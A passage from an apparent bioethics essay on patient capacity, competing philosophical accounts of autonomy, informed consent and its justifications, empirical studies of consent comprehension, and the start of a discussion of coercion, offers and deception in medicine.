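The designer of a capacity test has to decide which of these abilities matter and how much of each is enough. These are moral decisions, even if scoring the answers is not one. A low threshold leaves some people to make harmful decisions that are not really autonomous, while a high one takes decisions away from people who could have made them. The tests are also imprecise. Beauchamp and Childress cite reviews that found variable results, one of them covering twenty-three tests, and add that doctors' own judgments are often unreliable.

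Some bioethicists, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, propose a sliding scale, on which the level of capacity a patient needs rises with the risk of the decision. On this view, a patient could have the capacity to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it, with the same understanding in both cases. Beauchamp and Childress reply that a risky decision is not necessarily a difficult one. They would change only the standard of evidence, so that doctors check capacity more carefully when more is at stake. This seems the better view, because it lets a patient whose abilities are beyond doubt refuse any treatment.

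Beauchamp and Childress describe a hospital patient with an acute disc problem in her back. She wants to control the pain with a brace, which has worked for her before. Her surgeon, an eminent specialist and the only one in the city suited to treat her, presses her hard to have an operation. She is deferential by nature, and her illness has heightened her hopes and fears. When the surgeon asks her to sign the consent form, she is psychologically unable to refuse.

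If a nurse assessed her in private, the patient could presumably explain what the surgery and the brace involve and give a sensible reason for preferring the brace, which would meet even the strictest of the seven standards. Beauchamp and Childress nevertheless conclude that she is not competent to choose on this occasion, because they count the ability to communicate one's wishes freely as part of capacity. This seems to misidentify the problem. A finding of incapacity normally passes the decision to somebody else, but this patient only needs a chance to give her answer to someone other than the surgeon.

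Faden and Beauchamp's chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* better describes what went wrong by distinguishing authorising a treatment from submitting to it. People who authorise an operation use their own authority to give permission and take on some of the responsibility for it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal gives no permission. The back patient submitted to the surgery without authorising it, even though her signature may satisfy the hospital's rules.

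### Wanting to want something

The back patient did not want the operation, so almost any account of autonomy can explain why her signature was not an act of self-rule. Three other cases are better at separating the accounts:

- A lifelong deferrer has always done what doctors advise and believes that patients should. She understands the operation and agrees to it without a struggle.
- Beatrice, an example from Pugh, is a drug addict who embraces her addiction and would bring back her desire for the drug if it faded.
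- A man with high blood pressure, an example from Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, will take only drugs that have no sexual side effects. He accepts one that does have them, because he and his doctor both honestly believe that it does not.

The person who defers meets the three conditions and so chooses autonomously. Beauchamp and Childress see no conflict between autonomy and authority when someone chooses to accept that authority, and they give following medical advice as a prime example. Beatrice is autonomous on Faden and Beauchamp's version, since nobody else controls her, but her autonomy is doubtful on Beauchamp and Childress's version, because addiction can count as control. The man with high blood pressure did not choose autonomously, because he did not understand something that was decisive for him.

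In 1971, Harry Frankfurt took a different approach in a theory of free will that others soon applied to autonomy. He wanted to explain what is wrong with acting on a compulsion. Pugh illustrates the problem with Jane, an addict who knows that drugs are destroying the career and marriage she values, and who feels when she takes them that she does not really want to. A theory that lists addiction as a controlling influence correctly implies that Jane's choice to take drugs is not autonomous, but it does not explain why.

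Frankfurt's explanation starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something. Animals have these too, but people can also want a particular first-order desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Jane wants to act on her desire to abstain but takes the drug, so her will is not free, whereas Beatrice wants to act on her desire for the drug and does.

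Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy along similar lines, as the ability to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also required that a decision not result from manipulation, deception or the withholding of relevant information. On both accounts the lifelong deferrer is autonomous, although Dworkin's also requires that nobody manipulated her into deferring. The man with high blood pressure can count as autonomous too, since he wants to take the drug and approves of wanting to, but he would fail Dworkin's test if his doctor had lied to him. More recently, Dworkin has acknowledged a reason to think that even an innocent mistake diminishes autonomy.

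Beatrice's case is also a problem for these accounts, because her addiction may have caused her to approve of it, which would make her approval poor evidence that she governs herself. Frankfurt could ask whether she has a third-order desire that endorses her second-order one, but the same question would arise about that desire and every one above it. If he stops at some level, he has to explain why an unexamined desire there has more authority than the unexamined craving he started with.

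Beauchamp and Childress add that these accounts exclude too many ordinary choices. Shoppers buy snacks without ever having reflected on their desire for them, and people cheat on their spouses while wishing they were not the sort of person who does. Almost everyone regards these choices as autonomous. Beauchamp and Childress also borrow a case from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in which a patient has long said he would refuse invasive treatment at the end of his life. When the time comes he asks for it, because he finds he cares more about a few extra days than he had expected. His request goes against his settled values, but it would be strange to ignore it for that reason.

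DeGrazia and Millum keep the three conditions and add that the person must have decided, or been able to decide, in light of their own values. This doesn't require constant reflection. A shopper need not consult their values before buying a snack, as long as they could have put it back had they decided they should. The lifelong deferrer is autonomous only if she could have refused surgery had she decided it was wrong for her, and she may never have tried to refuse. Beatrice is not autonomous if her craving would have kept her from stopping had she decided to, although she has never decided to. The man with high blood pressure still isn't autonomous, because he lacks understanding.

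An example from Walker challenges this test. A parent sees a gun pointed at their child and steps in front of it without stopping to think. Walker argues that someone who truly acts from love has no other option, yet the act expresses who the parent is as fully as any act could. If the parent would have done it even after concluding that they should not, DeGrazia and Millum's test seems to imply that the act was not autonomous. They could reply that love is one of the parent's values, so the parent did act in light of them. But Beatrice could then claim that her drug is one of her values too.

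### Reasons and mistakes

Pugh looks at a person's reasons to try to explain why some influences undermine autonomy and others do not. On this account, an autonomous person wants something because they believe it is good in some way, so a mere whim is not enough. The desire must also fit with the person's other values and beliefs, an idea Pugh adapts from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom. Desires that fit together in this way tend to last, and the person can defend them with reasons. Pugh argues that they therefore represent the person better than an isolated craving does.

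Pugh also sets two requirements for beliefs. The person must hold the true beliefs they need to connect their options with their values. A man who agrees to a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile does not meet this requirement. The person must also reason well enough to use what they know. Maureen, an example Pugh takes from Walker, has HIV and refuses drugs that would greatly improve her chances of survival. She accepts the statistics but thinks they are irrelevant to her because, in her view, it is already a matter of fate whether she will die in the next ten years.

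An autonomous choice need not be the one others think best. Pugh discusses two smokers who both know the risks. Jim cares more about the pleasure of smoking than about living longer, so his choice can be autonomous. Jimmy believes he has stronger reasons to stop but keeps smoking, so he is not acting on his own judgment. Beatrice can also be autonomous if she sees something good in her life with the drug and that belief is neither irrational nor at odds with her other values. The woman who has always deferred to doctors chooses autonomously if she has reasons for trusting them. The man with high blood pressure probably did not choose autonomously, because he lacked a fact he needed.

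Pugh's account has more difficulty with a patient who refuses surgery and can say only that they don't want it. In *Re T*, the English case about refusing a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said that adults with capacity may refuse treatment whether their reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". On Pugh's account, some of these refusals would not be autonomous, and a doctor who looks for a patient's reasons may be tempted to accept only good ones. Pugh replies that the test is whether patients act on reasons as they themselves see them. That answers the objection that the account imposes the doctor's values, but it doesn't help a patient who has no reason to offer.

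English law does not fully follow Donaldson either. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, patients must be able to weigh the relevant information. A judge later found that a woman with anorexia could not, because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought.

Taylor denies that false beliefs make a choice less autonomous. Seamus grew up in Scotland and knew raccoons only from Disney cartoons, so he thought they were a few inches long. When he met normal ones in America, he called the police to report monsters. The actual size of raccoons made his belief false, but Taylor thinks it cannot settle whether Seamus directed his own actions. Similarly, a doctor who lies to the man with high blood pressure to get him to take the drug is directing the decision, but if the doctor is honestly mistaken, the man is still directing himself. Taylor holds that ignorance undermines consent instead,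 because consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does.

The philosopher Sarah Buss gives the best reason to disagree. If someone does one thing because they mistakenly believe it avoids another, then in an obvious sense they have not authorised what they are doing. The man decided to treat his blood pressure without risking his sex life, and that is not what he did. Taylor can accept much of this and say that it concerns consent rather than autonomy.

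The dispute matters when a patient refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding. If Taylor is right, that refusal is autonomous, and doctors who strap the patient down violate both the patient's body and autonomy. But then autonomy cannot explain why an informed refusal seems to deserve more weight than a mistaken one.

### Learning to defer

The lifelong deferrer can pass every test described so far. Some philosophers, many of them feminists, think this is a fault in the tests. They defend relational accounts, on which autonomy depends on a person's relationships and social conditions. A woman raised to obey may approve of obedience however deeply she reflects, because her upbringing shaped the values she uses to judge it. If the deferrer learned her deference in this way, her approval is a result of that upbringing and does not show that her choices are autonomous.

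In milder versions of this view, relationships are causes that can develop a person's ability to choose or, when they are oppressive, damage it. Beauchamp and Childress can accept this, and they would address oppressive relationships mainly through their principle of justice. A doctor can also act on it, for example by inviting the patient who defers to ask questions before accepting her consent.

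Stronger versions limit what an autonomous person can choose or value. Pugh mentions theorists who rule out a life of servitude or self-destruction, which would probably exclude Beatrice. On some of these views, a woman who wants cosmetic surgery because of an oppressive ideal of beauty is not autonomous, no matter how fully she endorses the desire. Pugh objects that autonomy should leave people free to reach their own views about what is valuable. Beauchamp and Childress make a similar point about Jehovah's Witnesses. If a religious upbringing made their refusals non-autonomous, many other choices based on trust in institutions would lose their protection too. A relational theorist can correctly answer that oppression differs from ordinary upbringing, but clinicians would still have to tell them apart.

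| Account | Lifelong deferrer | Beatrice | Man with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | Autonomous | Disputed | Not autonomous |
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| DeGrazia and Millum | Only if she could have refused | Only if she could have stopped | Not autonomous |
| Pugh | Autonomous if she has reasons to trust doctors | Autonomous if her reasons are coherent | Probably not autonomous |
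| Strong relational accounts | Not autonomous if oppression taught her to defer | Probably not autonomous | No distinctive verdict |

Several of these verdicts depend on something a doctor could not easily check.

### Walker's dilemma

Walker argues that the three conditions do not fully capture autonomy and that better accounts are too hard to apply. Walker begins with three patients who are generally autonomous and understand the relevant facts. William has had knee surgery and may never walk properly again unless he does his exercises at home. He fully agrees that he should do them but never gets round to it. Desiree is a feminist who believes that cosmetic surgery is immoral. She is horrified by her desire for breast implants, yet approaches a surgeon about getting them. Tim is thirty and has colon cancer that doctors could very probably cure. He refuses treatment because he has lost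 his taste for living. A psychiatrist finds no depression and expects the mood to pass, and Tim agrees that he would probably choose differently in a year.

All three act intentionally, with understanding, and without coercion, addiction or mental illness, but Walker thinks they still fail to rule themselves. To explain why, a theory has to describe how a person's will, reason and deeper values should govern what they do. Doctors have no good way to measure that. Even if they did, weakness of will would rarely justify interfering, and nobody thinks a hospital should force William to do his exercises.

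A defender of the three conditions can reply that all these choices are autonomous and seem troubling only because the patients will suffer for them. Walker answers that the patients fail at self-rule, which is the core of autonomy. This is convincing for William and Desiree, who act against their own judgment, but less so for Tim, who knows about his future interests and does not care about them. His indifference may be foolish, but it is not obviously a failure to govern himself.

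Beauchamp and Childress also reject more demanding theories for setting an ideal that few ordinary choices could meet. This is a good reason not to use such a theory to decide whose refusals count, but it does not show that William is governing himself.

*The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* takes the opposite view and defends a vital role in medicine for authenticity, the requirement that a desire be truly the person's own. Pugh's account also tries to restore the missing part. Both approaches can explain what is wrong in Desiree's case, and the explanation may even be useful there, because a surgeon is free to decline her request. In William's case, the explanation does not change what his doctors may do.

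Walker proposes respecting autonomous people instead of autonomous choices. Doctors should create good conditions for deciding and then generally abide by the patient's decision, whether or not it is autonomous. They can abide by Tim's refusal without thinking it autonomous, and if they override it, they have to justify doing so by the harm the refusal would do him. Walker also considers dropping autonomy from medical ethics and relying on competence and the right to be free from interference, but this would give too little weight to the duty to help patients decide.

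This works well for the back patient, since the surgeon's pressure spoiled the conditions for her decision and someone should ask her again. It also keeps most of what is useful in the three conditions by using them to check how doctors have treated the patient. But doctors still need to know who counts as an autonomous person, and for that they must go back to judging capacity. Ms G's doctors could give her every kind of support and still not know whether she was able to decide about dialysis.

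## Informed consent and the argument from autonomy

Doctors have no reliable way to measure whether a choice is autonomous, so they ask for consent. Most bioethicists think respect for autonomy is why doctors must ask. Several philosophers deny this, and their view gets some support from studies showing that people understand little of what they sign.

### Permission and its parts

A person who consents permits someone to do something under a particular description. In Nir Eyal's example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. He has not permitted the same touch for another purpose. His consent releases the physician from a duty not to touch him, but it does not create a duty to go ahead.

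Bioethicists commonly divide informed consent into five elements: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. Pugh's example of Joe, who is having a tumour removed from his diaphragm, can illustrate them. Without good pain relief afterwards, Joe's lung will probably collapse and he could develop fatal pneumonia. An epidural would work best but carries a very small risk of damaging his spinal cord. An intravenous drug avoids this risk but is much less effective.

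To give informed consent to the epidural, Joe must be able to make this decision (capacity). The anaesthetist must tell him about both options (disclosure), and he must grasp what he has heard (understanding). Nobody may force or trick him into agreeing (voluntariness). Finally, he must give permission (authorisation), so if he follows the explanation but says he will think about it, he has not yet consented.

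Permission need not be in writing. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has consented to a blood test. But an unconscious accident victim has not permitted anything, even if doctors say they "presume" consent. Eyal thinks the phrase is more defensible if it means only that the victim would probably have agreed if asked.

If an element of informed consent is missing, bioethicists call the consent invalid. The philosopher John Kleinig compares invalid consent to an invalid vote, which does not count as a vote. Pugh agrees about people who consent under threat, but not about patients who lack capacity. Doctors have a stronger case for treating a confused patient who goes along with the treatment than for treating one who resists, partly because a patient who resists is likely to suffer more distress.

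### Signing and authorising

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, a choice that meets their three conditions and gives a professional permission to go ahead. In the second, it is whatever counts as consent under the rules of an institution, such as a hospital or a court. A mature teenager may fully understand an operation and authorise it in the first sense, although the law does not recognise the permission. Conversely, the back patient's signature may have counted as consent in the second sense but not in the first.

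Institutional rules are cruder partly because officials have to apply them. A court can establish what a surgeon told a patient more easily than what the patient understood. Consent forms also have uses unrelated to autonomy, such as giving the hospital a record in case the patient sues.

English law sets two thresholds for informing patients. Under a 1981 ruling, consent protects a doctor against a claim of battery if the patient knows "in broad terms" what the procedure involves. To avoid a claim of negligence, the doctor must also make the disclosures that *Montgomery* requires. Pugh thinks autonomy supports this division. Patients who do not realise that an operation carries any risk do not know what they are agreeing to, so their decision is not voluntary. Those who know there is a risk but misjudge its size can still decide voluntarily, although better information would help them achieve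 their aims.

This seems too lenient in extreme cases. Someone who thinks a one-in-three risk of death is one in a million knows there is a risk, but has hardly decided to take the risk they actually face.

### How much to disclose

Doctors cannot disclose everything, and lawyers have used three standards to determine what doctors should disclose. Under the professional standard, doctors disclose what their colleagues customarily disclose. Under the reasonable-person standard, they disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant. Under the subjective standard, they disclose what the particular patient would find relevant, given that patient's aims.

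Suppose Joe is a professional athlete who believes life would not be worth living if he were paralysed. If anaesthetists do not usually mention very small risks to the spinal cord, the professional standard allows his anaesthetist to say nothing about them. A reasonable patient might want to know about the risk, or might think it too remote to matter compared with a fatal pneumonia. Only the subjective standard clearly requires the anaesthetist to tell Joe.

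Faden and Beauchamp favour a subjective standard because people's goals and values differ. But patients can be wrong about what is relevant. Pugh imagines Jerry, who keeps taking antibiotics for a viral infection and does not think it matters whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. Doctors also cannot always tell what a patient cares about. If patients could sue over any omission they later considered important, doctors would be tempted to recite every risk, and patients might miss the ones that mattered to them.

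The judges in *Montgomery* reduced this problem by combining the reasonable-person standard with a subjective one that covers only what the doctor knows or should know about the patient. Pugh proposes a different test with two conditions. First, the doctor should realise that the patient needs the information to appreciate facts that are likely to give them considerable reasons for or against a treatment. Second, an average person must be able to understand the information and use it in deciding. The first condition covers Jerry's mistake. The second is risky, because a doctor who dislikes explaining things could easily conclude that an average person would not understand.

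### From autonomy to consent

Defenders of autonomy have to explain both why it matters and how asking for consent respects it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent adults have the authority to decide what others may do to their bodies, and they have it because they are autonomous.
2. A doctor who treats a competent adult without permission takes that decision away from them.
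3. A patient's "yes" gives permission only if it is the patient's own decision, which requires capacity, understanding and freedom from control.
4. Therefore, unless there is a weightier reason not to, doctors must obtain informed and voluntary consent before they treat a competent adult.

The argument works better if autonomy is a right, the personal sovereignty that DeGrazia and Millum describe in *Autonomy*. Its first premise is not that making one's own decisions is always beneficial. Eyal finds no theory of well-being on which informed consent always makes a patient's life better, whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods. If consent always benefited patients, it would also be hard to explain how respect for autonomy could conflict with beneficence.

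Treating autonomy as a right also helps answer one of Eyal's objections. The philosopher David Velleman argued that removing the option of voluntary euthanasia can make patients more autonomous, because their families can no longer pressure them to choose it. Eyal adds that doctors could have the same effect by forcibly injecting an antidote, which would violate informed consent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to maximise autonomy, but someone who treats autonomy as a right can reply that doctors may not override a patient's decision in order to give patients more freedom.

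### Asleep, mistaken or not listening

Suppose a surgeon performs an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without consent. This grossly violates informed consent. But if autonomy is authority over one's own actions, it is unclear how the surgeon has interfered with it, since the unconscious patient was not acting. The philosopher David Archard makes a similar point about someone who harmlessly and painlessly puts a swab into another person's mouth without asking. On Mill's view, autonomy matters because it lets people lead their own lives, and the swab hardly affects how anyone's life goes. Archard concludes that the wrong is a trespass against the body.

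Pugh replies that even a right against trespass partly depends on autonomy. Its holders can usually waive it, and it is hard to see why a waiver should have authority unless they chose it autonomously. The second premise also concerns decisions rather than actions. The sleeping patient was entitled to decide whether to take part in the experiment, and the surgeon made that decision instead.

This answers the objection about the surgeon, but Eyal has another comparison that is harder to explain. Examining a man's testicles for cancer without his consent is seriously wrong, while looking carefully at a mole on his cheek from across a desk may not be wrong at all. Yet neither examination interferes more with his actions or plans. The difference seems to depend on which part of the body is involved and whether the doctor touches it. Autonomy can explain who has the authority to give permission,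 but not why permission matters so much more for the first examination.

The patient who refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding is a problem for a different reason, which is that medical practice requires doctors to honour the refusal even though it is not autonomous. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, gives a case that helps explain this requirement. A refugee is trapped in a shelter damaged by mortar fire. A medic could move the refugee at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely later, but the shelter has a 10 percent chance of collapsing first and killing the refugee. The medic and the refugee share no language. The medic gestures to suggest moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

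Dougherty argues that this is not valid consent, because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must therefore act in the refugee's best interests. A thumbs-down could still make it harder to justify moving the refugee.

A refusal can therefore be binding with less understanding than valid consent requires. Dougherty's account of why people need consent suggests a reason. Rights protect people from interference by default, and consent lets them relax that protection when they want to deal with others. Someone who relaxes it by mistake may come to harm, so valid consent requires knowledge. A person who refuses only keeps the protection they already had. Defenders of autonomy can accept this, because the third premise covers only permission. But they must then admit that the mistaken patient's refusal binds the doctor because the doctor never had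 permission to operate, not because the refusal is autonomous.

A mistake can still justify some kinds of interference. DeGrazia and Millum think that knowing more about stereos does not entitle anyone to stop another person from buying inferior speakers. They would allow interference if the buyer mistook cupboards for speakers and was about to buy them. Stopping a purchase is much less invasive than forcing surgery on someone, which may be why doctors must tolerate more serious mistakes in patients who refuse operations.

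Other patients could understand but do not try. Suppose a researcher gives a participant a simple and fair explanation, and the participant ignores it. The participant's consent does not meet the usual conditions for autonomy, but it seems unfair to blame the researcher. Eyal offers defenders of autonomy two replies. The first is that, because autonomy matters, a researcher who notices the problem has a reason to explain again or recruit someone else. The second is that a participant who had a real opportunity to decide autonomously already had autonomy over the matter.

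Dougherty defends a view close to the second reply, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian who takes a short cut through the site is injured. Whether the officials can blame the pedestrian's choice depends partly on whether they warned people adequately. Doctors likewise have a duty to put patients in a good position to choose. If a doctor does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will cause sterility, and the patient would have refused had he known, the doctor cannot rely on the patient's signature.

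A doctor who has explained properly can sometimes rely on the consent of a patient who chose not to listen. Patients who try and fail to understand a side effect can also accept the risk, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. But Dougherty does not extend this to every fact; the refugee, for example, cannot take responsibility for not knowing about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives.

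This suggests a weaker third premise that requires patients to understand the central facts and have a fair chance to learn the rest. It is more plausible than requiring them to understand everything doctors must disclose.

### Othello's false beliefs

Taylor's view that false beliefs need not reduce autonomy challenges the third premise more directly. In a 2004 paper, he argued that Iago undermines Othello's autonomy in Shakespeare's play, but that an Iago who believed his own story would not, because he would not be trying to control Othello. A doctor who carelessly forgets to mention a risk is not trying to control the patient either. Taylor concluded that the duty to inform patients must be based on something other than autonomy, and proposed that it is based on their well-being.

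White (2013), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Autonomy and Informed Consent*, replies that failing to inform someone may not undermine their autonomy, but informing them can enhance it. Failing to give a ship's captain a map does not take over the steering, as seizing the helm would, but the map would help the captain steer through dangerous waters. White argues that doctors have a special duty to inform patients, because patients depend on their knowledge and have to trust them.

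Taylor also objected that if autonomy required people to understand the implications of their actions, they would be autonomous only when their plans succeeded. White answers that, on Faden and Beauchamp's account, people need to understand only the consequences that a reasonable person could foresee. If someone has surgery for chronic pain knowing that it has a 30 percent chance of failing, its failure does not show that they misunderstood the decision.

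White doubts that well-being can replace autonomy as the basis for informing people. Some patients do not want to know their prognosis, so telling them may frustrate their desires. Information can also matter for reasons other than satisfying desires. Telling an ethical vegetarian that a meal they long to eat contains meat may not reduce the longing, but it lets them act on their convictions.

White's reply explains why doctors should inform patients, but not why consent is invalid when they fail to. If the careless doctor has merely missed a chance to enhance the patient's autonomy, the patient's consent might still be valid. On Dougherty's account, it is invalid because the doctor had a duty to provide the information and cannot rely on consent that resulted from failing to do so. This holds even if Taylor is right that the patient's choice was autonomous.

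### Other reasons for consent

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, writing with Neil Manson, defends informed consent as a protection against wrongs such as assault, deceit and coercion. Doctors normally may not cut people open or give them drugs without permission. On this view, a patient who consents waives one of these prohibitions for a limited purpose.

Manson and O'Neill argue that consent procedures cannot rest on autonomy, because they do not ensure that patients choose autonomously. Doctors must respect a patient's choice whether or not it is autonomous. If the rules protected only rational, autonomous choices, they would be too demanding for most patients.

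Pugh replies that no procedure could ensure autonomy, because patients have to contribute to the decision themselves. A good procedure can still make autonomous choices easier and protect them. Pugh also argues that a waiver matters only if the person autonomously decides to give it, and that Manson and O'Neill have therefore not removed autonomy from consent.

Their account also has trouble with honest misunderstandings. If a doctor gives an excellent explanation but then finds that the patient has missed a crucial risk, the doctor should make some effort to explain again. Preventing abuse does not explain this duty, since nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Eyal acknowledges, however, that a defender of the view could add another justification for it.

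In *Patient Autonomy and Withholding Information*, Rees agrees with O'Neill that consent does not settle whether an act is permissible. A surgeon who needlessly amputates a leg may wrong the patient even if the patient agreed. Rees also distinguishes valid consent from respect for autonomy. A patient can validly consent to oral contraception even though a doctor or relative disrespected her autonomy by pressing her to choose something else. Another patient might receive every support and still give invalid consent because they falsely believe that an operation is reversible.

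Rees's doctor prescribed a drug without mentioning that it could have a permanent side effect. Rees argues that the doctor was wrong not to disclose this, but that the consent was still valid. Rees also thinks doctors can occasionally support autonomy by withholding information, if a patient has clearly and forcefully expressed a wish to manage their life that way.

Eyal discusses several other justifications for informed consent, each of which explains some cases better than others:

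| Justification | What it explains well | What it has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting health | Why patients need protection from careless doctors and overzealous researchers | Why doctors must honour refusals that endanger the patient |
| Preventing abuse | Why doctors may not lie or use threats to get consent | Why doctors should explain again after an honest misunderstanding |
| Public trust | Why even medically safe examinations need consent | Why a violation is wrong if the public could never discover it |
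| Self-ownership | Why even harmless touching needs permission | Why doctors must inform patients |
| Preventing domination | Why research participants may withdraw at any time | Why closely supervised doctors still need consent |
| Personal integrity | Why some parts of the body need more protection | Whether pressure without physical contact is also wrong |

Autonomy does not explain every case, but it explains why doctors must inform patients and why patients have the final say. Personal integrity is a natural addition because it can explain why an unwanted examination of the genitals is worse than an unwanted look at a mole. Gerald Dworkin observed that someone who dislikes the house an architect has designed can always move, but "I cannot move from my body." Pugh sees no problem with combining justifications, since autonomy can be an important reason for consent without being the only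 one.

### What people understand when they agree

*The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review of studies that tested research participants' comprehension, found that only a small minority clearly understood every aspect of their consent. Participants best understood voluntary participation, the freedom to withdraw and blinding (keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment), but the review describes the level of understanding even on these topics only as "over 50%". Participants had particular difficulty with risks, side effects and randomisation (using chance to decide who gets a treatment and who gets a placebo). The reviewers could not assess the risk of bias because the studies were neither randomised nor blinded for the outcomes related to consent.

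An earlier review by Tam and colleagues found somewhat better comprehension in clinical trials. According to *Broad consent in the emergency department*, understanding of the individual components of consent in that review ranged from 52.1 to 75.8 percent.

Comprehension can be much worse than this. In *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, researchers questioned people who had taken part in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia. Only 26.3 percent understood that the survey was for research, 27 percent knew that they could withdraw, and 46.7 percent understood the risks.

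One common mistake is the therapeutic misconception, in which participants do not realise that a trial is meant to produce scientific knowledge and may not benefit them. In *Consent to research participation*, about 280 German pupils answered questions about a consent form. About 87 percent rated it easy or very easy to understand, and 84 percent knew how researchers would allocate the drug and the placebo. Yet 58 percent believed the study drug would help them get better, and only 33 percent chose the intended answer, that participants would gain no personal benefit.

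Interviews with patients who had incurable cancer showed a similar confusion. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, one patient had heard that a computer would select treatments at random but thought it would use information about their condition to choose the more appropriate one. A staff member recalled patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?"

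People's own sense of being informed is a poor measure of what they know. In *Valid consent in the acute hospital setting*, a survey of about 52 patients, 96 percent were satisfied that their decision was informed, but 26 percent were dissatisfied with what they had heard about treatment options. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1 percent of patients said they generally understood what they had agreed to, but for individual parts of the form, between 9.8 and 16.4 percent of their later answers did not match the recorded consent, mostly because patients had left the answer out.

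Consent forms written for a particular operation can improve patients' understanding. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, another systematic review, includes a British project with 160 orthopaedic patients at one hospital. Adding a specific form to the standard one raised understanding from 57 to 81 percent for one operation and from 58 to 82 percent for another. The benefit was less clear in a randomised trial with 100 urology patients. Those who received a specific form estimated the risk of needing another operation more accurately, but the two groups did not differ in how well they understood the likely benefits or estimated the risk of complications.

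Switching from written to spoken consent does not reliably fix poor comprehension either. In *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, patients who gave spoken consent scored higher on side effects, but those who gave written consent scored higher on randomisation. Both groups averaged only 25 out of 100 on blinding.

Dougherty points out that if valid consent required people to understand everything that doctors and researchers must disclose, malpractice would be widespread. If no feasible reform could ensure such understanding, insisting on it would also prevent valuable treatment and research. This is a good reason to reject such a demanding standard, but not to abandon informed consent, because a patient who has forgotten half the risks can still refuse an operation and the surgeon must comply. Many of the people in these studies may also have understood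 enough to give valid consent, since not every detail on a form is central to the decision.

Some failures are more serious because people do not know that they are taking part in research, or that they can leave, and they need this information to decide whether to participate. Such failures show that researchers are not meeting the requirement of informed consent, not that the requirement is mistaken.

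Randomisation is a harder case. The bioethicist David Wendler argues that researchers must disclose it but that participants need not understand it. This is plausible if the treatments are equally good and equally burdensome, but less so for people with incurable cancer, who may lose time with their families by joining a trial. If they think a doctor or computer will choose the treatment that suits them best, they misunderstand something that could decide whether they take part.

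Longer forms are unlikely to correct such mistakes, because a list of every serious risk can become too long to understand. Eyal suggests that complete disclosure may still be valuable for transparency and accountability. Researchers could therefore keep the full list in the document and use the conversation to check that participants understand what the study is for, how it will affect their treatment, and that they can say no.

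## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A patient can understand every line of a consent form and still sign it only because someone has threatened them. An autonomous choice must therefore be free of control by others as well as informed. But other people influence almost every decision, usually harmlessly. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum divide influences into those that change a person's options and those that change how the person sees those options.

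### Changing the options

Coercion can remove a person's options through physical force, as when hospital staff hold a patient down on a bed, or through a threat. A robber who says "Your money or your life!" takes away the victim's option of keeping both. An offer adds an option. Researchers who pay volunteers, for example, propose to make them better off if they take part.

It can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. A robber threatens to kill his victim unless he hands over his money, and a surgeon honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation. Both the victim and the patient face death if they refuse. One possible difference is that the robber proposes to make the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, while the surgeon proposes to make the patient better off.

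That explanation fails in another of DeGrazia and Millum's cases, in which a public-sector pharmacist refuses to hand over medicine unless the patient pays a bribe. A patient who refuses is no worse off than if the pharmacist had not been there, so the demand would count as an offer, but it is plainly a threat. DeGrazia and Millum therefore use a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave someone worse off than they *should* be. The patient should have received the medicine without a bribe, so the pharmacist is threatening him. The surgeon is not responsible for the patient's illness and is only offering to treat it.

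The moral baseline has drawbacks. Most people think the government coerces citizens when it threatens to fine them for not paying taxes. Under the moral baseline, however, this isn't coercion if the government has a right to impose the fine, because the threat would not leave anyone worse off than they should be. The baseline also makes coercion depend on what people owe each other. Two people who disagree about whether a drug company must sell a medicine at an affordable price will also disagree about whether "pay or go without" is a threat.

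An offer can be more powerful than a threat. Most people would ignore a threat to spill water on their shoes, but a parent might agree to almost anything in return for chemotherapy that their child could not otherwise get. Coercion is harder to justify because, unlike most offers, it typically violates someone's rights.

Offers can still be wrong. International guidelines for health research warn against "undue inducement", paying people so much that they join a study against their better judgment. DeGrazia and Millum point out that it is not irrational to do something for money that one would not do for free. Payment is a problem only if it leads people to do something they would reject if they were thinking clearly, for instance by making them play down the risks. The limited evidence suggests that payment does not impair people's decisions.

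Low payments may be the more common problem. Researchers who infect healthy volunteers with malaria to test a drug usually pay them several thousand pounds. Suppose a recruiter cuts the payment in an area of high unemployment because people there will accept less. This is exploitation, which means taking advantage of someone's vulnerability to get an unfair share of the benefits. The volunteers may fully understand the deal and want it, so the main objection is that it is unfair.

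Some people would also call it coercion if researchers offered free dialysis to a man who could not otherwise afford it, on condition that he joined their study. DeGrazia and Millum disagree, provided the researchers have no duty to treat him. They think the offer is bad for him in one respect, because he has to accept whatever terms the researchers set, which makes him subject to their will. But withdrawing the offer would leave him without dialysis, so it may be better to improve the terms.

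### Changing how the options look

Deception means deliberately getting someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is untrue. A doctor can do this with a lie, such as "This won't hurt a bit", or by leaving something out. A surgeon who lists infection, bleeding and pain as possible side effects but omits stroke deceives a patient who reasonably assumes the list covers the serious risks.

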